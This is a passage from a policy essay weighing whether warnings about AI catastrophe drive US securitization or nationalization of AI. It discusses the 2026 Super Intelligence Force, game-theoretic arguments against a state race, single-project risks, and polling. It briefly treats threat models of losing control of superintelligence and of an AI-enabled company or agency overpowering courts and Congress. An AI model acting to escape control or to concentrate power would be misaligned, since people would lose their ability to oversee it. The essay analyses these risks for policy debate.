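Another explanation for Washington's response is competition with China. Clayton gave this explanation himself, telling The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would make it easier to deal with the dangers. The Justice Department's memorandum also puts American leadership first. Clayton's argument resembles Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead makes safety possible, and it turns a danger to everyone into a reason to beat one rival. This is good support for the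 critics' third premise.

Trump opposed regulation because he thought it would slow American companies in their race with China. That competition can't explain why he created the Force in October 2026, since he had been just as determined to beat China a year earlier.

Another possibility is that the government was only coordinating its agencies, not securitizing AI. The Force has no announced budget or legal authority, and its work so far consists of studies, committees and dates. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), citing Reuters, says the Force will examine how the government can respond better to incidents under its existing authority. WilmerHale notes that recent cuts to staff and budget have weakened the federal cybersecurity agency, which would be surprising if the government believed that AI threatened the nation's survival.

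Even Clayton's appointment is weaker evidence of a security approach than his title suggests. He was a Wall Street lawyer, then chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, and had run the intelligence agencies for only two months. El Cronista reports that he takes finance as his model for overseeing AI, because regulators there worked with the banks to develop ways of measuring risk. But Trump gave the job to the head of the intelligence agencies rather than to the commerce secretary, whose department already tests models, and he put a Pentagon official in charge of the reporting system. The first officials to hear of a serious AI accident may therefore be people whose job is to protect the country from its enemies.

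Coordination best describes what the government had done by early December. The warnings and the incidents together explain the timing, and competition explains why the measures were so mild. This evidence weighs against the critics' argument. The officials who took the danger most seriously were in Congress, and they mostly proposed tests, limits and bans. Sanders also wants half the shares, and the 2025 bill by Hawley and Blumenthal raises the possibility of nationalization, but neither proposal had become law.

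### What the Force could recommend

The Force's report should make it easier to choose between these explanations. If the warnings worked indirectly, the report should recommend measures against loss of control and cite the models' behaviour as the reason. Such measures could include compulsory tests or a power to halt training, which would be close to what Amodei has asked for. The report would support the critics as well only if it also proposed that the state take over the most dangerous work, on the grounds that no private company can be trusted with it.

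If competition is the main cause, the recommendations should help the United States build faster or hold other countries back. They might include federal land and power for data centres, tighter export controls, a federal law overriding state rules, or classified development with the companies. Classified development would be a large step toward government control, even though its justification had nothing to do with the warnings.

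A report would support the coordination view if it recommended keeping the accord, giving companies one place to report incidents, and dividing the remaining work among existing agencies after the 120 days. Even mandatory incident reporting could fit this view if Congress passed it in the usual way and a civilian agency received the reports. It would look much more like securitization if the reports went to the intelligence agencies and stayed secret.

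The companies' conduct could affect the outcome, because their deadlines under the accord fall before the report is due. If several of them haven't hired auditors by January, officials who prefer compulsory rules will find it easy to argue for them. But Sacks leads the risk study, and he is unlikely to recommend new powers over a danger he doesn't believe in. If his study did recommend them, that would be strong evidence that the warnings had worked.

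## Whether state control would make AI safer, and what warners can do

The Super Intelligence Force could recommend in its February report that the government and the companies develop the most dangerous AI together, in secret. The critics' advice to the warners depends on their sixth premise, that this would be worse than private development under civil law.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) is one of the most detailed arguments against a state project. For the sake of argument, Katzke and Futerman accept two beliefs held by supporters of a race to superintelligence. These are that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are well informed, rational and mainly concerned with their own survival. They then argue that anyone who believes this should want to avoid the race, because of three dangers.

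The first is war. Like Hendrycks and his co-authors, they argue that rivals would have reason to attack an American project before it succeeded. They see only three ways an attack might be avoided. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have nobody to race. The government might hide the project, though its size makes that unlikely. Or China might think it could win, in which case the race would be too close for the Americans to spare time for safety. Better security doesn't help much either, because China keeps up if spies can steal the work and has more reason to attack if they can't.

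The second danger is losing control of the system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general. They point out that rivals could match gradual progress, so only a sudden leap in ability would give a decisive advantage. Such a leap would also leave researchers the least time to find new methods of control if the old ones stopped working.

The third is concentration of power at home. A system that could defeat foreign armies could also defeat any American institution that tried to restrain the people in charge of it. In a shorter version of the argument, Katzke and Futerman ask how Congress could oversee an agency that had such a system, or how courts could enforce rulings against that agency.

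They don't think the race is inevitable. They describe it as a trust dilemma, a situation in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but prefers to race if the other races. In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the chance that the other country holds back. Holding back is the better choice if:

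10p > 2p + 1 × (1 − p)

This is true whenever p is more than 1/9, or about 11%, so a country would need very little trust in the other. But the result depends heavily on how much better restraint is than racing. If restraint by both were worth 3 points instead of 10, each country would have to believe the other was more likely than not to hold back.

Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a rational government would build superintelligence despite the danger. American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as an uncontrolled one, they will build theirs. The example is a reply to Sears, who thought that a threat to humanity must also count as a threat to every nation. But the conclusion is easy to reverse. The officials should hold back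 if their project also added more than ten percentage points of risk of an equally bad war or dictatorship, or if inspections cut the chance of China building a superintelligence to below 10%.

This is a strong argument against racing, but it only partly supports the sixth premise. A private company could also lose control of a superintelligence or use it to dominate the country, and Beijing might attack a private data centre as readily as a government one. A state project adds secrecy and an openly military purpose. The argument also doesn't apply to a government that takes control of AI companies to stop them. The inspections that Katzke and Futerman hope for could miss secret work in a commercial data centre.

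### Leicht's five costs

Leicht's objections apply whenever decisions about AI move to security agencies, with or without superintelligence. His first objection is to secrecy. Officials can dismiss outside experts for not having seen the classified systems, and can keep decisions about risk away from voters by calling them matters of national security. Policy organizations can't contribute much without access to the same secrets. The missile gap supports this objection, since the Air Force's mistaken figures lasted partly because so few people could check them. The White House's unpublished framework for testing AI models shows that officials can impose some of this secrecy without state ownership.

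The second drawback is that state control is hard to undo. Once officials have classified the information, companies rely on defence contracts and the Pentagon has a new item in its budget, all of them have reasons to keep things as they are. Governments do sometimes give up control. Congress opened atomic energy to private companies after eight years, and officials lifted the June order against Anthropic after about 18 days. But the secrecy rules for nuclear weapons outlasted the state monopoly, so secrecy may be harder to reverse than ownership.

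Leicht's other three costs are more speculative. If governments restrict AI to themselves and their allies, the resulting inequality between countries could lead to conflict. State control could also weaken the competition and private investment behind the American lead. A race between armed forces could lead developers to cut more corners than a commercial race would. The Atomic Energy Commission put weapons and the promotion of nuclear power ahead of safety, which is some evidence for this last worry.

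### The safety case for state control

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe think state control might be the best of several bad options. Their main reason is that it could reduce the number of organizations with dangerous systems. Every additional developer is another that might release something it can't control, or put it in the hands of someone with terrible aims. Suppose five developers each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and these chances were independent. The chance that at least one of them did so would be:

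1 − 0.95⁵ = about 23%

A single developer with the same record would have a 5% risk. The real difference between one developer and several would be smaller, since developers use similar methods and could all make the same mistake. A state project rushing to beat China might also be much more dangerous than any one company. In this example, the state project would still be safer if its own risk stayed below 23%.

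Nuclear weapons provide a hopeful precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to stop other countries from getting the bomb while building thousands of their own. Washington and Beijing might have the same interest in keeping powerful AI to themselves, and could make this more acceptable to other countries by sharing the medical and economic benefits. The precedent applies less well to AI because software is harder to track than nuclear material, as Thompson noted.

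A government could also protect model weights better than a company. It has intelligence agencies that study foreign spies, and it can impose clearances and isolated networks that would ruin a commercial product. This advantage has limits, since Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite wartime secrecy.

The last benefit is relief from commercial pressure. A state laboratory doesn't have to release a model to pay its bills or satisfy investors, so it could spend longer on testing. But politicians have deadlines too, and officials who fear a rival may be less patient than shareholders. People who argue that state control would make AI safer often admit that a race between governments could cancel the benefits, and that the people who ended up in control might be dangerous.

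### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) separates the number of projects from who owns them. The state could control several companies without merging them, and one private company could outgrow all the others. The paper finds that merging the projects has unclear effects on most of the things people care about.

A merger would end the race among Western companies, but regulation could slow that race too. Competition also has some benefits for safety, because companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. The effect on the race with China could go either way. The United States might gain a longer lead by pooling its computing power, which would give it more time to pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow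 the United States by blockading Taiwan. American officials who had justified the merger by the need to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause.

The effect on security is just as uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but spies would try harder to get in. If the merged project grew larger than the separate ones put together, it would also have more staff to bribe and more buildings to break into.

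Forethought's researchers worry most that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no competitors with the skill to notice wrongdoing, less reason to sell its best models to the rest of the world, and closer ties to the president. They discuss ways to limit this, such as letting the project train and test models while private companies adapt and sell them. But a government can abandon such limits once it has power, whereas competing companies have to sell to the public to survive. The researchers tentatively conclude that a merger would be "probably net bad".

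They also put the risk from misaligned AI at under 10%, lower than many people do. This affects the verdict, because someone who put that risk at 50% might accept a greater danger of dictatorship for even a modest gain in safety. They think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. Most arguments for and against nationalization ignore this point.

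### A company stronger than the state

The sixth premise assumes that courts and regulators can keep a private developer in check. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, doubts that this will always be true. Cotra (2026) writes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the leading companies were within a few months of one another, but that a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in ability if AI systems took over AI research and greatly sped it up. The police and armed forces might then depend on one company's AI to protect them from everyone else's AI, and from the company itself. The company could also keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons.

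Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, whether the project belongs to a company, a country or a group of countries.

Cotra suggests two rules for AI companies and wants an outside party to check that they comply, but she doesn't conclude that the state should own the companies. Companies would have to sell to the public any model they use internally. They would also have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with safeguards to stop a chief executive from secretly giving them a different loyalty.

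The first rule would have forced Anthropic in April 2026 either to sell Mythos Preview to everyone, despite the model's hacking abilities, or to give up using it internally. The rule would prevent a secret lead but spread dangerous abilities, which people who favor state control on safety grounds want to stop. The second rule is more promising because it would also limit a government. Katzke and Futerman have a similar idea, comparing a superintelligence that refuses unconstitutional orders to a soldier who refuses illegal ones. But the Pentagon has already excluded Anthropic for limiting what its models may do, so it may not welcome models that judge whether its orders are legal.

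One of Cotra's readers thought partial or full nationalization was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. He expected the executive branch to control what values the models were trained to follow, which he saw as another dangerous concentration of power. If he and Cotra are both right about the dangers, the important question is who can overrule the people in charge, whether in a company or a government.

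### Where the two sides disagree

The disagreement about state control depends partly on how suddenly AI will improve. Cotra, who fears an all-powerful company, and "The Manhattan Trap", which argues against a state race, both assume a rapid leap. If progress is gradual, several companies and countries will have similar capabilities and regulators will have time to learn, which weakens both the case for seizing a company and the case against a state race.

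Whether state control would make AI safer also depends on why the government wants it. A government that took over the laboratories to slow them down might well make everyone safer, but one that did so to win a race probably would not. Clayton's emphasis on being first suggests that the present American government would be trying to win. The sixth premise is therefore more convincing as a claim about a centralized American project in the next few years than about governments in general.

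People also differ in whether they distrust government or technology companies more. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* describes a 2026 poll in which 52% of voters called big technology companies the greater threat to the country's future and 47% chose big government. In 2019, 58% chose government and 35% chose the companies. But CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports little faith in government policy on AI either. Voters who distrust both might reasonably want each to check the other, which would be harder if the government took control of the companies.

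Defenders of private development often compare a state project with well-regulated companies, while supporters of a state project compare it with companies under hardly any regulation. Forethought's researchers admit that their conclusion could be wrong if useful rules prove impossible to pass. In early December 2026, the actual alternative to state control was still voluntary promises and informal requests, which are much weaker than the civil law the sixth premise describes.

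### How security language can weaken safety standards

Security language can do harm even if the state never takes over a company. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that talk of an arms race and of existential risk has helped the AI industry replace established safety standards with weaker ones. Both work at the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the large AI companies.

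Engineers in older dangerous industries first decide how much risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks people accept in daily life. He thought experts should measure the risk and elected governments should decide whether to accept it. Engineers then design systems to meet a numerical limit. Under one standard, for example, a safety system at the highest of four levels may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

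Developers must then make a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system meets the limit when doing a specific job in specific conditions. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies have borrowed the term for much vaguer claims, for example that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the catastrophe or giving a probability. Companies also test models' general abilities, but these tests reveal little about whether a model can pick out targets in a war. Aviation regulators would not certify a "generic" vehicle on the basis of such tests.

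Some critics use the term "safety revisionism" for applying established safety terms to AI models that haven't met the standards those terms imply. An official who hears the familiar terms may think a model has met military standards when it has not. Fear of China then gives the official a reason to deploy it quickly. The Pentagon's task force on generative AI, for instance, ended with a new unit for "rapid" experimentation rather than a framework based on older safety methods.

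Their technical complaint is convincing, and Amodei said something similar when he told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Their explanation of why agencies deploy AI hastily is less convincing. They group fear of China and fear of extinction together, but their examples mostly involve fear of China. They offer no case in which a warning of extinction persuaded an agency to accept a lower standard. They also dismiss dangerous AI capabilities as speculative, which was easier to do in April 2025, before the hacking tests and break-ins of 2026.

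Warners can still learn from the paper to be specific about what they ask for. If they ask the government to prevent catastrophe, officials decide what that means. Asking for a maximum probability of a defined harm, set by a legislature and checked by outsiders, makes it much harder for an agency to claim that safety requires secrecy.

### What surveys show about threats and control

No published experiment appears to test whether warnings of catastrophe make people want the state to take over AI companies, though existing studies answer related questions. Researchers could test this well by randomly assigning people to read a warning about extinction, China or jobs, or a neutral text, then asking them all about licensing, secrecy and state ownership.

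*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilize people, and warnings about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. In another experiment, with 1,200 Americans, frightening messages about catastrophe raised people's estimates of the risk most, but hopeful messages increased support for regulation more. The frightening messages had their clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. Neither result suggests that fear of extinction quickly turns into demand for a state project, though neither experiment was designed to test this.

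*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which people judged policies whose features the researchers varied. On average, they preferred government authority to private authority, safety to innovation, and international rules to national ones. The preference for international rules was strongest for military AI. People who saw AI as a high risk also supported regulation more, but this correlation doesn't show that warnings changed anyone's mind.

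Naming a rival may have a stronger effect than mentioning extinction. Singer (2024), in *Public Opinion and National Security*, used surveys and natural experiments in Britain, Taiwan and Israel to study how the public reacts to threats involving new technology. He found that people became more willing to bear economic costs when competing with an adversary, and that they reacted hawkishly to attacks even when good defences protected them. He did not study support for state control of AI, but his results suggest that warners should worry more about mentioning China than extinction.

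Ordinary polls show that many Americans want the state to have more power over AI. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies:

| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
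| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

The AI Policy Institute campaigns for AI regulation, and none of these pairs included state ownership. Among its other questions on oversight in *The AI Safety Majority*, support was lowest, at 59%, for the one about national security testing. Security language may therefore not be the best way to win over voters, even if it wins over officials.

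State ownership is also popular, apparently for economic reasons. In a Verasight survey of 1,690 adults, 69% supported making AI companies transfer half their shares to a public fund, and The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* links this support to layoffs at technology companies. In the same survey, 81% wanted the government to be able to block AI systems it considered too risky, according to InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows*. Warnings about extinction may increase support for blocking risky systems, but support for public ownership would probably be high without them.

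### Whether warners should say less

The case for silence is that warnings could cause more harm than they prevent. Suppose a campaign of warnings lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point and raises the chance of a state takeover by ten. Silence is then better only if a takeover is more than a tenth as bad as extinction. Few people would think a government stake in OpenAI is that bad, though some might think a permanent dictatorship is.

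Nobody knows the real numbers, and critics distrust this kind of calculation. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object that such probabilities are personal guesses and that extinction, once included, outweighs every other concern. They want to hold companies accountable for the AI that already exists instead, including its effects on workers, elections and communities near data centres. Changing the subject in this way would certainly give security officials less material. Loi and colleagues also argue that fears about the distant future suit the companies because they don't threaten profits. That was a fair suspicion in 2025, but OpenAI has since paused training and shelved a model over such fears.

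The best argument against staying silent is that the danger may be real. If it is, the public needs to know about it to choose any remedy, including the civil ones that Sacks and Thierer prefer. A company that hid a serious danger to avoid government control would also give the public a good reason to want that control.

Governments would also still learn about AI's dangers if an executive stopped warning about them. Hugging Face itself disclosed the July attack, British testers measured what Mythos Preview could do, and some laws already require developers to report serious incidents. Independent researchers and rival companies could still speak publicly, and officials would still hear from people who describe AI as a contest with China.

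Private warnings may be the worst choice for anyone who fears secrecy. If companies tell only intelligence agencies about a dangerous model, those agencies will decide what happens next while the public and most of Congress know nothing. Warners should keep some details secret, such as instructions for an attack, but they should usually disclose that a danger exists and how serious it is.

Officials who learn of a danger late may also act more harshly. The Cairo Review essay predicts this reaction if they discover a jump in AI capability too late. The federal takeover of airport screening, for example, became law about ten weeks after the attacks of September 2001. Earlier warnings might not have prevented that change, but legislators who have time to compare remedies are more likely to consider milder ones. This argument for speaking early is plausible but unproven, because nobody can observe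 how the same emergency would have gone with more warning.

### What warners can say instead

Warners can describe AI as a threat to humanity without mentioning rival countries. They lose little by doing so, and the seven-country experiment suggests that the public likes international rules. But officials have few powers to act on behalf of humanity. Katzke and Futerman address this problem by arguing that a race threatens the survival of any country that enters it. *The Selfish Moratorium* summarizes a related 2026 paper, in which Roussel and colleagues argue that self-interest could lead countries to stop building superintelligence. Warners can therefore talk to officials about national survival without naming an enemy, as long as the threat they describe is the race itself.

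Warners can shape the government's response more by asking for a specific civil measure than by asking it to "do something" about extinction, which leaves the choice to whoever has the most power. A bill can specify who inspects a model, what evidence justifies blocking it, how long the block lasts and which court hears the appeal. Legislators can still add harsher options, as Hawley and Blumenthal did when they moved from licensing to a bill that mentions nationalization. But a detailed request gives opponents of a takeover an alternative to support, and makes it easier to see when officials have gone beyond what anyone asked for.

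Some warners could also oppose state control openly. Leicht thinks they could form a coalition with free-market Republicans and people who want to stay out of foreign arms races. The coalition would have to include people who think the danger is exaggerated. Free-market Republicans have also not stopped this administration from buying shares in companies or restricting models. Still, supporters of a takeover would find it harder to quote someone who warns that AI might kill everyone if that person also says the Pentagon should not run it.

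This advice doesn't suit every warner. Altman has said a government project might be better, and some researchers would accept nationalization if it stopped the work, so neither could honestly promise to oppose it. They could instead say what they would accept, such as a state power to halt training, and what they would not, such as a secret programme to continue it. Company executives also have an interest in remaining independent, so their opposition to a takeover is less persuasive than opposition from a researcher who would lose nothing if it happened.
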